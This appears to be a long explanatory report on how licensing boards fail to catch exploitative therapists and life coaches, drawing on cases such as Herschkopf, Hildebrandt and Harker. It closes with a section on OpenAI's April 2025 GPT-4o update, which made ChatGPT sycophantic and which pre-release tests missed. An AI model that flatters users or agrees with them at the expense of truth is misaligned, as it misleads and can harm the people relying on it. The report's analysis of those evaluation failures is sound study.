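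The old rules also limited what patients could do afterwards. In 1999 one former patient wrote to her therapist asking for $20,000 back. The state could not discipline the therapist because she had not held a licence when she treated the patient.

### The custody cases

In 1985 a member named Marice Pappo had a daughter without the leaders' permission. One day she came home and found that other members had handed the baby to a babysitter. Klein, her therapist, told her it would be best not to see her daughter again until the child was three. Pappo's fight for custody led to "Escape From Utopia", a long article in the *Village Voice* in April 1986, and local television picked up the story. The article made some small errors, such as reporting a rule that nobody could sleep more than five hours a night, but according to the *London Review of Books* it mostly understated what was going on.

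The lawyer Randy Kandel represented a mother, evidently Pappo, who had left the group with her infant daughter. The father, still a member, sued to get the child back. Two fathers who had left the group, Michael Bray and Paul Sprecher, also sued for custody of children still living in it. In *Litigating the Cult-Related Child Custody Case*, Kandel (1988) explains why custody suits could succeed where others failed. Courts presume that adults, but not children, act freely, so a former patient who says her therapist controlled her mind has a hard case to make. A custody judge has to decide which home is better, and can ask who feeds the child, who chooses the school and how long the mother is allowed to hold her baby.

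Kandel's firm refused to reveal where the mother and baby were living, saying the group might attack them. The judge had to decide whether that fear was reasonable, so he held several days of hearings on how dangerous the group was before considering either parent's fitness. Former members testified about physical and psychological control. Parents described having to give up their children, and young adults who had grown up in the group described how it had affected them. During the hearings, a second parent who had left the group was attacked, allegedly by a member of its security force.

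Kandel was an advocate for one side, and the parties resolved her client's case before the judge made formal findings on this testimony. But several witnesses gave similar accounts that the other side could challenge, which is better evidence than one angry patient's word.

The parents were also lucky in their timing. A month before the first case, New York had started assigning each lawsuit to a single judge throughout, and related cases could go to the same judge. All three Sullivanian cases went to Justice Walter Shackman, who could therefore compare the families. One mother who limits her child's feeds to a few minutes may simply be an unusual parent, but when several families do such things on a therapist's orders, it suggests a policy. The parents could also share the cost of expert witnesses against a group with far more money.

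However, Shackman would not try the group as a whole. He refused the two fathers' request for a joint trial because each family needed individual attention and a joint trial might suggest that he ought to decide both cases the same way. Kandel concluded from this that lawyers should show how the group's practices affected a particular child. She also advised expert witnesses to describe those practices and their effects, and to avoid the "battle of theories" over matters such as brainwashing.

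Former members kept the cases going through years of litigation by testifying, doing clerical work and supporting the parents. They had formed an informal network to help one another adjust to life outside the group. Suing meant publicly exposing a life that the parents had shared with their friends for years, but parents had an unusually strong reason to sue anyway, because they stood to lose their children. The suits could not directly help childless members, and therapists had advised many patients not to have children.

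### The end of the group

After the *Voice* article more members left, and those who remained could not keep up the mortgage payments on the group's buildings. Some members believed they had bought shares in a co-operative, but the leaders had never registered one, so the shares did not exist.

The state acted late. According to The Nation, two of the leading therapists agreed to surrender their licences in 1991 after facing multiple misconduct charges, and many others later had theirs revoked. The public record of these cases is thin, so it is hard to tell who first complained, when the investigations began or how many therapists were disciplined. The Nation does not name the therapists or describe the charges, and by surrendering their licences the two presumably avoided a long public hearing like the one California held. In a 1998 notice, the New York State Education Department told anyone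 who wanted disciplinary decisions from before 1994 to phone or write for them.

Newton died in December 1991. Some members followed a few of the therapists to New Rochelle, just outside the city, where Harvey and Klein reportedly ran a similar community from their home. Under the law at the time, even a therapist who had surrendered a licence could apparently keep working there as a psychoanalyst.

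## Isaac Herschkopf and the slowness of complaint-based discipline

Isaac "Ike" Herschkopf was a fully licensed psychiatrist in Manhattan, so he did not depend on the gap in New York law that let Saul Newton practise. He worked alone, and his patients did not live together. He taught at New York University's medical school and sat on the board of a fellowship programme in professional ethics. In April 2021 a state hearing committee found him guilty of gross negligence, fraud and undue influence in his dealings with three patients. One of them, Marty Markowitz, had left him in 2010 after almost 30 years and then complained to the state, which brought charges only after a podcast made the case famous.

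### Markowitz and his psychiatrist

Markowitz was 39 when he first saw Herschkopf in June 1981. He had degrees in business and law, but both his parents had recently died, he had broken off an engagement, and he was fighting an uncle for control of the family's fabric company. His rabbi recommended Herschkopf, who was still in his late twenties.

Markowitz described what followed in *A Shrink's Abuse Of Power?*, an article by the Jewish news agency JTA. He said that over about 18 months, Herschkopf cut him off from his sister Phyllis, her children and his close friends. Phyllis worked at the company, and Herschkopf had him reduce her pay several times and later fire her. When Markowitz followed Herschkopf's instructions to leave her out of a family celebration, she took inherited money from the siblings' joint account. That must have made Herschkopf's warnings about her seem justified. If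 she sent a birthday card, Markowitz had to bring it to a session for Herschkopf to interpret. The siblings did not see each other for 27 years.

Herschkopf offered his own family as a replacement. In 1984, again on Herschkopf's instructions, Markowitz set up a charitable foundation and left it his whole estate, with Herschkopf as sole executor. Herschkopf became president of the fabric company and joint owner of Markowitz's Swiss bank account. He also used Markowitz's summer house in Southampton, on Long Island, as if he owned it, while Markowitz slept in the guest quarters and typed the manuscripts of Herschkopf's books. Markowitz estimated that he paid Herschkopf about $3 million in fees over the years.

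Herschkopf's colleagues had chances to notice. According to 27 East's *'The Shrink Next Door' Podcast Illuminates How A Psychiatrist Took Over* (2019), the guests at his summer parties included other patients and medical colleagues. But Markowitz cooked and served drinks, and most guests took him for the caretaker.

Clues also appeared in print. In 2001 Herschkopf wrote to *Esquire* under an alias and identified himself as the psychiatrist of the writer Shalom Auslander. In 2006 Auslander published a thinly veiled account of Herschkopf in the *New York Times*. Auslander may not have minded the letter, but a psychiatrist writing to a magazine about his patient raises questions that an agency waiting for complaints had no reason to ask.

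Markowitz left for reasons unrelated to oversight. He moved the company to cheaper premises in New Jersey, started running it himself and regained some confidence. In 2010 he had a hernia operation, and Herschkopf never called to ask how he was. When Markowitz wrote to say he wanted a break, Herschkopf warned him that manipulative employees would take his business.

A Manhattan psychiatrist who read about the case wrote to the New York Jewish Week that such a patient "cannot be expected to be the whistle-blower" and that the profession needed a way for colleagues to report one another. Markowitz did blow the whistle, but only once he was free of Herschkopf. As a patient, he saw no grounds for an official complaint, however unhappy he was.

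### From complaint to charges

Accounts differ on when Markowitz first complained. Bloomberg's *New York Levels Allegations Against Shrink Next Door Doctor* dates his formal complaint to 2016, six years after he left, while JTA reported that he had complained to the health department in 2012. Markowitz approached several oversight bodies and professional groups, so he may have written to the department before he filed anything it treated as formal. Either way, he waited years without visible progress, and whenever he asked, the department told him only that the matter was under investigation.

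The American Psychiatric Association did no better, since an association has little power over a doctor who is willing to leave it. Markowitz said that Herschkopf resigned his membership after the association notified him of a coming investigation.

Other patients could not have known about this because state law barred the health department from confirming complaints or investigations. When JTA searched the department's disciplinary records in 2019, it found nothing under Herschkopf's name. The rule protects doctors from false accusations, but it also keeps a doctor's patients from learning that someone else has complained. In January 2020, Governor Andrew Cuomo proposed letting the state disclose investigations (Fader, 2020, *NYS to Publicize Physician Misconduct Investigations*).

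Joe Nocera, a business journalist who had bought the house next door, began looking into the story in 2012 while working for the *New York Times*, which never ran it. He told it in "The Shrink Next Door", a podcast from Bloomberg and Wondery that began on 21 May 2019 and topped Apple's podcast chart. By late June the department had assigned a new investigator. One of its lawyers, Daniel Guenzburger, phoned Markowitz several times for details of the relationship and interviewed a second patient. On 5 August the department posted its charges online.

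Guenzburger was still asking Markowitz for basic details three years after the formal complaint, so the earlier investigation probably had not got far. The department does not explain its timing, though, so it may have been close to acting anyway.

Nocera had identified only about a dozen former patients in his earlier reporting. After the podcast, about two dozen others contacted him, including former patients and relatives of patients, according to Bloomberg's *The Shrink Next Door’s Other Patients* (2020). One father said his children had stopped speaking to each other because of Herschkopf. A former patient recognised details of her husband's murder in an excerpt from one of Herschkopf's unpublished crime novels. People who contact a journalist after a damning podcast are not a fair sample of Herschkopf's patients, and Nocera did not report any reply from him to their allegations. Still,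 several said Herschkopf would find a patient's anger at someone and stoke it for years.

### The hearing and the appeal

The hearing began in late September 2019. Markowitz testified for three days, half of that time under cross-examination. Those three days took three months to schedule because the people hearing the case were volunteers with day jobs. Herschkopf was still giving evidence in March 2020 when the pandemic stopped the proceedings, which resumed online that summer. In July 2020 he still had his licence and was still seeing patients.

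Herschkopf's two main defences were that he had stopped treating Markowitz as a psychiatrist around 1983 and had then worked as his business consultant, and that the professional ethics of the 1980s did not forbid a psychiatrist from having social or business ties with a patient. Outside the hearing, he called 90 per cent of the podcast untrue or out of context, and pointed out that Nocera played tennis on Markowitz's court. That was a fair objection to relying on the podcast alone, but the committee heard Markowitz in person.

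Bloomberg's *‘Shrink Next Door’ Doctor Is Ordered to Surrender New York License* reported that the committee rejected both defences and upheld all 16 charges. Accepting the first would have let a therapist escape the rule against dual relationships by announcing that therapy was over, even if the patient depended on him as much as before. The second defence was historically weak, because in 1987 a California judge had condemned the therapists at the Center for Feeling Therapy for taking money and free labour from patients. Herschkopf's arrangement with Markowitz also lasted until 2010, long after the period he was describing.

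The case involved other patients besides Markowitz. A woman the committee called Patient B, who did not testify, had rewritten her will to make Herschkopf's daughters her sole heirs. Patient C asked during a session whether she could name him in her will, and he answered, "You wouldn't be the first person asking me to do that." He also held sessions with her while they jogged, at a discount because she was helping him train for a marathon, and kept no progress notes on those sessions. Supervisors and investigators rely on notes to find out what happened in a session, so a therapist who keeps none is harder to check.

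Herschkopf appealed to a state review board, which upheld the findings in late 2021 and ordered him to surrender his licence within five days. According to Bloomberg's *Shrink Next Door Psychiatrist Ike Herschkopf Must Surrender License*, the board doubted that retraining would "protect the public from his egocentricity". The order came eleven years after Markowitz left him. If the formal complaint dates from 2016, the state took about five of those years to act on it. The leaders of the Center for Feeling Therapy lost their licences almost seven years after it closed.

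### How many harmed clients complain

Most clients in Markowitz's position probably never complain. The best figures are on sex between therapists and clients, which is easier to define and count than control over someone's life.

For *Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists*, Pope and Vetter (1991) sent a questionnaire to 1,320 licensed psychologists chosen at random from across the United States. Of the 647 who gave usable answers, half had treated at least one patient who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist. They reported 958 such patients and thought that about 90 per cent had been harmed. Only 12 per cent of the patients had filed a formal complaint, counting malpractice suits and complaints to ethics committees as well as licensing boards.

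The psychologists reported from memory what patients had told them, and two of them could have counted the same patient. They may also have missed complaints that patients filed later. However, every patient in the survey had gone back into therapy, where a professional could explain that the earlier therapist had broken the rules and help with a complaint. Clients who never saw another therapist had no such help, so the complaint rate among all harmed clients may well be lower than 12 per cent. The data are also 35 years old, and public attention to sexual abuse has probably made people more willing to report it since then.

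An earlier Californian survey by Jacqueline Bouhoutsos and colleagues found that a similar share of psychologists, about 45 per cent, had treated such patients. But only 16 per cent of those surveyed replied, and psychologists who had seen a case had more reason to answer. The survey therefore supports the national survey only modestly, and it does not measure how often these patients complain.

Pope and Vetter drew on other research to explain why patients stay silent. Some do not know that sex with a therapist is forbidden, cannot find the right agency, or expect it to do nothing. Others see a new therapist who does not want a colleague exposed. Clients are likely to know even less often that a therapist is not allowed to become president of their company, so complaint rates for financial and social control could be lower still.

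A second therapist willing to help can make a large difference. Garry (2024), in *Matter of Mandelstam v McDonald*, upheld New York's decision to revoke the licence of Arnold Mandelstam, a psychiatrist whom two patients accused of making obscene sexual remarks. One patient also said he had touched himself in front of her. Each woman was seeing a separate therapist, and both therapists testified, one of whom had notes of what her patient had told her.

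Mandelstam argued that the patients' mental illnesses made them inherently unbelievable, much as Corriere had tried to discredit his accusers by diagnosing them. The court rejected this argument. Four colleagues and four other patients spoke well of Herschkopf, but the hearing committee gave their testimony little weight because it was not central to the charges. No other professional in Markowitz's life could have done for him what those therapists did.

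### How long investigations take

The health department's investigations have become slower since Markowitz complained. Newsday found from the state's annual reports that the New York office that investigates doctors took an average of 268 days to complete a full field investigation in 2014 and 664 days, or nearly two years, in 2023. The roughly three years between Markowitz's formal complaint and the charges were long even by the 2023 average. The averages exclude the hearing and any appeal. They also cover all doctors, so investigations of psychiatrists could be faster or slower.

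Douglas Nadjari, a lawyer who defends doctors, told Newsday that "delay is our best strategy" because patients lose interest, witnesses move away or die, and files go missing. A doctor can usually keep practising while a complaint is pending.

Money is part of the explanation. The office's budget stayed roughly flat for 20 years, before adjusting for inflation, while the number of physicians rose by 48 per cent. The health department also blames a shortage of medical experts and the slow rebuilding of its staff after the pandemic, though it says it can still investigate every complaint fully.

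The office received more than 8,500 complaints in 2023, and the disciplinary board took 284 final actions. That ratio of 30 to one is hard to interpret, because many complaints may be trivial or mistaken and some of the actions must have come from complaints made in earlier years. Serious actions fell by 35 per cent over a decade in which the number of doctors grew, which is better evidence of a change. Thomas Lee, the board's chairman, said that it now relies more on private warnings, which correct a doctor without ending a career.

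Critics suspect that doctors go easy on doctors. Each hearing committee has two physicians and one non-physician. State law requires at least 85 per cent of the board's physician members to come from names put forward by medical societies, hospitals and similar bodies, according to the New York State Senate's *State board for professional medical conduct; proceedings*. Lee is a senior official of the state medical society, which lobbies for doctors. He says he takes no part in hearings, and the health department found no conflict of interest. The committees do need physicians, because people without medical training often can't judge whether a treatment met the standard of care.

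New York isn't especially lenient with doctors: the watchdog group Public Citizen counted 1.02 serious disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 physicians there from 2021 to 2023, above the national average of 0.81 but well below Ohio's 1.82. These rates are only loosely related to how well boards protect patients, since a high rate can mean a vigilant board or a lot of bad doctors.

Individual cases support the charge of slowness. A lawyer for two women told reporters for Type Investigations' *Did New York Let Doctors Get Away With Sexual Misconduct* (2021) that at least two women had complained to the New York office about Robert Hadden, a Manhattan doctor, between 2012 and 2014, years before he lost his licence. He is now serving 20 years in prison for sexually abusing patients. Mark Milano won a federal lawsuit against a surgeon who had refused to operate on him because he had HIV. When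 Milano sent the judgment to the health department, it told him to file a formal complaint, and he gave up.

### What scandals cannot show

Herschkopf's case became famous because the checks on him failed for so long, and the same is true of the Center for Feeling Therapy and the Sullivan Institute. Successful checks rarely get publicity, such as when a supervisor refuses to sign off a trainee's hours, or a therapist decides not to borrow money from a client because he might lose his licence. We can therefore learn from famous failures how checks break down, but not how often they work.

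Surveys of therapists get closer to an answer. *Sex Between Therapists and Clients*, a review that pooled national surveys, found that about 4.4 per cent of therapists admit to sex with a client (7 per cent of men and 1.5 per cent of women). In *Psychiatrist-patient sexual contact*, a national survey of psychiatrists, 7.1 per cent of the men and 3.1 per cent of the women admitted it. Some offenders surely lie or throw the questionnaire away, so the true figures are probably higher. Even so, most therapists seem to obey the ban on sex with clients, the most important rule of their profession.

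We can't credit licensing for that, because these surveys covered trained professionals and there is no matching figure for people who do the same work without a licence. One study compared psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers using the same questions and found no significant difference in how many admitted sex with patients. Psychiatrists train for years longer than social workers, so additional training does not appear to prevent this kind of abuse, though basic training might.

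The trend is weak evidence of deterrence. Surveys of psychologists in the 1970s suggested that as many as 12 per cent of male therapists had been sexually involved with a patient, well above the pooled 7 per cent. Over the following decades, patients won lawsuits and some states made the conduct a crime. Therapists may have behaved better as a result, but the penalties also gave them a stronger reason to deny the conduct, even in an anonymous survey. The figures can't show how much of the change is due to each.

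Removing a therapist's licence prevents more harm if the therapist would otherwise have offended again. One specialist who had treated, supervised or evaluated 48 therapists after sexual misconduct counted 12 repeat offenders. As far as the specialist knew, the other 36 had each had one long relationship with a patient. Therapists who have been caught have a strong reason to admit to only one patient, so the true share of repeat offenders is probably higher than a quarter. The count also leaves out therapists who exploited patients for money or labour, as Herschkopf did with at least three. A faster decision in his case would have protected others.

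States can suspend doctors quickly. In June 2026, Florida issued an emergency suspension against a psychiatrist whose patients said he had demanded that they undress during mental health appointments, according to WPLG's *Boca psychiatrist suspended after patients say he demanded they undress* (2026). New York's health commissioner has repeatedly suspended doctors after an arrest and before any conviction. An emergency suspension protects patients while the case continues, but it can shut down an innocent doctor's practice. It suits an accusation of sexual assault better than a case like Markowitz's, in which each step could pass for friendship or business advice and the harm became obvious only when someone considered the steps together.

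Private warnings might stop that sort of conduct early, before a psychiatrist moves from accepting a favour from a patient to accepting a house. But New York keeps these warnings confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether doctors who received them behaved better afterwards.

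## Jodi Hildebrandt and therapists who move outside the licence

Jodi Hildebrandt held a Utah counselling licence for almost 19 years, but towards the end she called herself a life coach. The state disciplined her in 2012 for revealing a client's private information. It did not act against her again until September 2023, after police had arrested her for abusing two of her business partner's children. No American state requires life coaches to have a licence, so therapists who dislike their profession's rules, or who have lost their licences for breaking them, can go on giving much the same advice as life coaches.

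### What the regulator knew

Utah licensed Hildebrandt as a clinical mental health counsellor in July 2005, and two years later she founded ConneXions, a relationship-counselling business. Many of her clients belonged to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Their bishops, the lay leaders of local congregations, often recommended her and paid her fees from church funds.

In 2008, one bishop sent Hildebrandt a married couple, Adam Steed and his wife. Adam was a student at the church-owned Brigham Young University. His father, Paul, described what followed in The Salt Lake Tribune's *How a father tried to warn LDS, BYU officials* (2023). Adam had been a victim of child sexual abuse, and Hildebrandt put him in group therapy with sexual abusers. When he tried to leave her care, she told the university and the church that he was an abuser himself. The university expelled him but later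 took him back.

In late 2008, Paul Steed complained to one of the church's outside lawyers, who advised him to go to Utah's Division of Professional Licensing. The Steeds hired their own lawyer, who subpoenaed the university's notes on Adam. The notes let them show that Hildebrandt had passed on a client's private information without his consent. She admitted it, and in 2012 the division put her on probation for 18 months.

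The division had therefore heard much worse allegations than the ones it acted on. It disciplined Hildebrandt for the disclosures, which the Steeds could prove with documents. After her arrest, Jamie Belnap, a Utah therapist, argued in The Salt Lake Tribune that the licensing board should not have let her return to independent practice. Nobody could have predicted child abuse from a breach of confidence, but giving a client's secrets to institutions that could punish him was worse than carelessness. After 18 months she had no more supervision than any other therapist.

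The church's Family Services agency stopped recommending Hildebrandt in 2012, but some bishops kept sending her clients. Six people who saw her after that spoke to the newspaper, and nearly all said they could not have afforded her without church money. She often charged couples $2,000 to $3,000 a month.

### What former clients said later

Stephanie Jones, a client in 2018 and 2019, said Hildebrandt told her that no other therapist would help her as much and that she would fall apart if she left. Ethan Prete met Hildebrandt through ConneXions during the pandemic, when his marriage was in trouble. He said she ordered him to cut off friends and relatives, told him and his wife not to speak to each other, and once asked him to live in a tent to "humble" himself. *When Utah therapists lose their licenses, some turn to life coaching instead*, a 2024 investigation by The Salt Lake Tribune and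 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reports his account that Hildebrandt said that without "all these rules and regulations" she had free rein to change people's lives.

These clients spoke publicly only after Hildebrandt's arrest, which may have affected how they remembered her. Jones did credit her with some useful lessons about boundaries. The division cited none of their accounts when it later acted against Hildebrandt. It releases complaints only if they lead to discipline, so outsiders can't tell whether any client complained between 2012 and 2023.

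### The arrest and the licence

On 30 August 2023 a 12-year-old boy escaped from Hildebrandt's house, and a neighbour called the police. He looked malnourished and had duct tape on his wrists and ankles. His mother was Ruby Franke, a parenting YouTuber and Hildebrandt's business partner. Police found his younger sister, who also looked malnourished, in the house and arrested both women.

Under the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Non-Disciplinary Limitation Stipulation and Order*, Hildebrandt agreed not to practise as a counsellor until the division had resolved her case. She admitted no wrongdoing and had to keep her licence active in the meantime, presumably so that the division could still revoke it. News reports had instead said that she surrendered her licence in September.

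On 27 December Hildebrandt pleaded guilty to four counts of aggravated child abuse. She admitted that the children had to work barefoot in the summer heat without enough food or water, and that she and another adult had told the boy he was evil and possessed. In February 2024 a judge sentenced her to four consecutive terms of one to 15 years.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing revoked Hildebrandt's licence that May, after she failed to respond to its case against her. The only ground in its *Default Order* was her criminal convictions, so the division never ruled on how she had treated clients after 2012.

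### How therapy becomes coaching

A licensing law can restrict a title, as New York's old law did with "psychologist", or it can restrict a kind of work. Utah restricts mental health therapy, which centres on diagnosing and treating mental illness. When someone complains about a life coach, investigators from the state's licensing division ask whether the coach diagnosed them, created a treatment plan or treated them for a mental health disorder. The division's director, Mark Steinagel, told The Salt Lake Tribune that it can do nothing if the coach did none of these.

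Much of what people discuss with therapists falls outside diagnosis and treatment. A coach can tell a man every week that his wife will leave him unless he obeys, as Prete said Hildebrandt did, without diagnosing or treating anything. A therapist who did the same would risk her licence. A company can choose its label in a similar way by selling a chatbot as a wellness product.

Calling herself a coach probably did not free Hildebrandt from the rules as completely as she thought. She still had a licence, and the division could discipline her for conduct outside the consulting room, as it eventually did. But by 2022 she had removed her therapy credentials from her website, so a client who knew her only as a coach had little reason to think of complaining to a licensing body.

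Other therapists became coaches after losing their licences, as Richard Corriere of the Center for Feeling Therapy had done in the 1980s. The two news organisations found 43 Utah mental health professionals since 2010 who had surrendered their licences, had them revoked or denied, or let them expire while suspended. From LinkedIn profiles and business websites, the reporters found that about a third, or roughly 14 people, appeared to be still working in mental health, some as coaches. The state had judged several of them unsafe because of sexual misconduct with patients.

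Steinagel called this "very frustrating" and said his office could not stop former therapists from coaching. It could only monitor whether they were practising therapy. The office received about one complaint a month about coaches. Over a decade, it cited 25 people for unlicensed mental health work, four of them life coaches, and prosecutors brought no criminal case against any coach.

Citations did not always work. Denim Slade gave up his therapy licence in 2019 after two reports of inappropriate conduct with female clients. He admitted crossing boundaries with one woman and denied the other allegation. Three months later the division fined him $250 for advertising that he could treat trauma, and it cited him again the next year for similar advertisements. Slade said that he had never done therapy as a coach and had not realised the later posts were still online.

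The division lacks power over coaches, but it has used an agreement to stop a therapist from coaching. Another therapist, accused of misconduct for a second time, agreed to stop all practice, including life coaching, during the investigation. Such an agreement doesn't require the division to define coaching for everyone else, but the therapist has to consent, and one who has already given up his licence has less reason to.

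### Scott Owen and a client's word

The division has full authority over licensed therapists, but it still has to decide whom to believe. In March 2016 a 22-year-old man, whom reporters call Andrew, told the division that Scott Owen, a counsellor in Provo, had groped and kissed him in sessions and called it treatment. Owen was a regional church leader who specialised in helping gay members of the church.

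An investigator asked Andrew to go back wearing a recording device, which he felt unable to do. The division then offered both men a lie-detector test. Owen refused, and Andrew's result suggested he was being deceptive. Researchers warn against testing victims of sexual abuse this way, because questions about the abuse can provoke a strong emotional reaction whether or not they are telling the truth. Andrew withdrew from the investigation and would rejoin only if someone else came forward.

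That November the division reprimanded Owen for the one thing he admitted, hugging Andrew. The Salt Lake Tribune's *A Utah Therapist Built a Reputation for Helping Gay Latter-day Saints* reports that the division thought its response appropriate on the evidence it had. But Andrew had also told a friend and a second therapist, who had called Owen's conduct a "gross violation". In New York, testimony from the later therapists of Arnold Mandelstam's patients helped the state revoke his licence. In Owen's case the division seems to have relied mainly on his denial and the failed test.

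Owen practised for nearly two more years and did not have to tell his patients about the reprimand. One of them, Jonathan Scott, says Owen groped him throughout the investigation. Scott learned of the reprimand only years later, when his partner found it online. After more patients complained in 2018, Owen surrendered his licence without admitting anything. The public documents did not show that the complaints were sexual. He stayed active in his therapy business until reporters published the allegations in 2023.

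Police began investigating only then. More than a dozen former patients described inappropriate touching, but prosecutors could bring charges in only three cases because the time limit had passed for the others. Owen pleaded guilty to abusing two patients and no contest in the third case, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to 15 years to life, according to ProPublica.

### Peter Gill's resignation

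Peter Gill, a psychologist in Newton, Massachusetts, tried to leave his profession before it could discipline him. He ran the Cambridge Psychotherapy Institute. Wallace Ralston, a former patient, said that some patients there also worked as therapists. Ralston complained to the state board and the American Psychological Association in the mid-1980s, and called Gill "effectively a guru".

Gill tried to resign from the association, but it refused his resignation and expelled him in December 1984. Its policy was to keep anyone under investigation as a member so that it still had jurisdiction. The American Psychiatric Association apparently did not do the same when Isaac Herschkopf resigned decades later.

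The state board had more trouble. In July 1985 it dropped its first case because a magistrate had found the charges too vague, and Gill then resigned his licence. His lawyers argued that the law allowed him to resign and that he could not afford to keep defending himself. A board member replied that a licence could end only through non-payment or a vote of the board. The board refused the resignation and voted to start a new case, according to a news report reposted by the Cult Education Institute.

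Gill had already founded a religious group, the Society of Natural Science, which included his institute. In an earlier report that the Cult Education Institute also reposted, his lawyer called this "a natural outgrowth" of the therapy. States generally don't regulate religious counselling, so Gill might have been able to continue much of his work without a licence.

### Steve Bearman and a mother's complaint

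Steve Bearman had a research doctorate in psychology but never had a clinical licence. He ran the Interchange Counseling Institute, a San Francisco school that enrolled about 160 students a year at its peak, including some licensed therapists.

In February 2016 the mother of one student wrote to the California Board of Psychology. She said Bearman had seduced her daughter and forced her into a naked group encounter, and that her daughter then had a psychiatric breakdown. The board asked for receipts, appointment cards and the daughter's cooperation. The mother could not promise that cooperation, because her daughter had gone back to Bearman. She gave the board her daughter's phone number and suggested that someone visit the young woman.

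The board instead ordered Bearman to stop advertising himself with words such as "psychologist" and "therapist". State law allowed him to call himself a counsellor or coach. In May, once he had changed his online profiles, the board told the mother he was "in compliance". She asked how that dealt with his sexual involvement with patients, and an analyst replied that the board had insufficient evidence of a violation.

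The board had limited power over unlicensed people, but it could have referred the complaint to the police. An official said the board would do this with an allegation of sexual misconduct, but East Bay Express' *No Accountability for Interchange Counseling Institute Founder Steve Bearman* reports that it did not do so here. The school stayed open for more than another year, and four women say Bearman sexually assaulted them during that time. It closed in September 2017 after his staff confronted him. Eighteen former students and employees then sued him, and his lawyers argued that some of the claims were invalid, partly because they came too late.

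### The case against licensing coaches

In early 2024 Utah senator David Hinkins introduced a bill to make life coaches register with the state. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 251* (2024), would have let the state revoke a coach's registration for misconduct. Kevin Franke, the father of the abused children, urged lawmakers to pass it, but it never got past a first hearing. Proposals in New Hampshire and Oregon had already failed, Oregon's after coaches objected.

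Legislators then asked the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review to study the question. Its *Sunrise Review Life Coaching* (2024) recommended against both a mandatory licence and a voluntary register. The office looked at about 220 coaches online and found more than 100 titles, including "horse coach" and "soul-sourced consultant". It concluded that anyone who gives advice for money could count as a coach. Slade made the same point when he asked whether the state should also regulate people who teach piano or coach Little League.

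Getting a licence would also take coaches time and money, and they would probably pass some of the expense on to clients. Utah is short of therapists, and coaches fill part of the gap. The office judged ordinary coaching no riskier than other private transactions, and noted that fraud, abuse and unlicensed therapy are already illegal.

It objected to a voluntary register because a bad coach could advertise as "state-registered" and coaches hiding from the government would not sign up. A mandatory register like the one Hinkins proposed would deal with the second problem but not the first.

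The office did find signs of harm. About 40 per cent of the coaches it reviewed seemed to be offering help with mental health conditions, and only about a tenth of those coaches were licensed therapists. It also surveyed every licensed therapist in the state, and a third of those who replied had seen at least one client who reported harm from a coach or similar practitioner. Only 23 per cent replied, probably the most worried ones, so the office treated the figure as a likely upper limit. The survey counted therapists who had seen such a client, so it can't be used to estimate what share of coaching clients are harmed.

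The objections to a general licence are strong, but they apply much less to individual coaches whom the state has already judged unsafe as therapists.

### Utah's 2025 law and the Harker case

Utah took the office's advice and widened the definition of therapy. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Behavioral Health Amendments* (2025) expanded the definition to include treating "interpersonal dysfunction" and claiming to have the skills to provide therapy. Proving that someone made such a claim is easier than proving that they treated someone, because an investigator can read an advertisement without a client's testimony. Heather Frazier, a coach, objected that the wording on interpersonal dysfunction could stop coaches from helping parents and teenagers talk to each other.

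The law took effect on 7 May 2025. In KSL's *New law aims to crack down on unlicensed life coaches*, Jeff Shumway, who heads the office, said that the division's work was "complaint driven" and that the law would let it pursue coaches proactively. But legislators gave the division no new money for investigators. They created an enforcement fund that depends on fines, and fines for unlicensed mental health work had totalled just over $10,000 in a decade. The division cited nearly 1,000 people across all professions in 2024, and ProPublica found that none of them were identified as working in mental health.

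Coaching was still largely unregulated in Utah in October 2026, when a licensing board considered the case of Maurice Harker, a therapist who had become a life coach. A former patient, Mia Chard, had reported in 2021 that he held her down in sessions and covered her nose and mouth, saying he was ridding her of a demon. In a phone call she recorded, Harker agreed that he had put his hand over her mouth. When she told him she couldn't breathe, he answered, "I know." His lawyer says Harker has consistently maintained that he did not harm her.

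Harker let his licence expire in 2022 while the division was investigating. The division still moved to revoke it, partly because he had never written a treatment plan for Chard or kept session notes. A therapist can lose his licence for failing to write a treatment plan, but the lack of one helps a coach show that he isn't doing therapy.

The church stopped bishops from paying for Harker's counselling in September 2022, months before the division filed its case. In 2024 it also cautioned them against using church funds for life coaches, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In LDS Church-funded sessions, she says her therapist restrained and injured her* (2026). Whoever pays for the sessions, unlike a licensing board, can refuse to fund them regardless of the practitioner's title, but clients can still pay for the sessions themselves.

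In February 2026 Harker pleaded no contest to two misdemeanours, which the court will dismiss if he completes probation and pays Chard $28,000. On 1 October the board recommended barring him from applying for a therapy licence for five years, which the division's director still had to approve. The Salt Lake Tribune's *A Utah licensing board wants to ban a former therapist* (2026) reported that several of the people who spoke up for him were life coaches who work for him. Harker told the board that he had not sought a licence since his old one expired, and he was still seeing clients as a coach.

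## ChatGPT and GPT-4o: flattery, flagged conversations and lawsuits

From May 2024 OpenAI's ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4o, a model many people came to use as a confidant. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. That August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI, and dozens of other plaintiffs followed. OpenAI has explained what went wrong with the update, but most of what the public knows about the conversations in the lawsuits comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

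### The April 2025 update

The update, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April, combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, details ChatGPT had stored about them, and recent information. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as an extra signal of quality.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before release. Staff ran offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Safety tests mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users, but they also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced employees chatted with the model to see how it felt to use. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people react to two versions of a product.

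The offline results were generally good, and the users in the trial liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured it.

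OpenAI therefore had to weigh good trial results against the unease of a few employees who had tested the model. It went with the trial results and later called that "the wrong call". The trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in training, and a model that has learned to please raters will do well when more raters try it. The testers were judging the model by a different standard, so their doubts deserved serious weight even though there were only a few of them.

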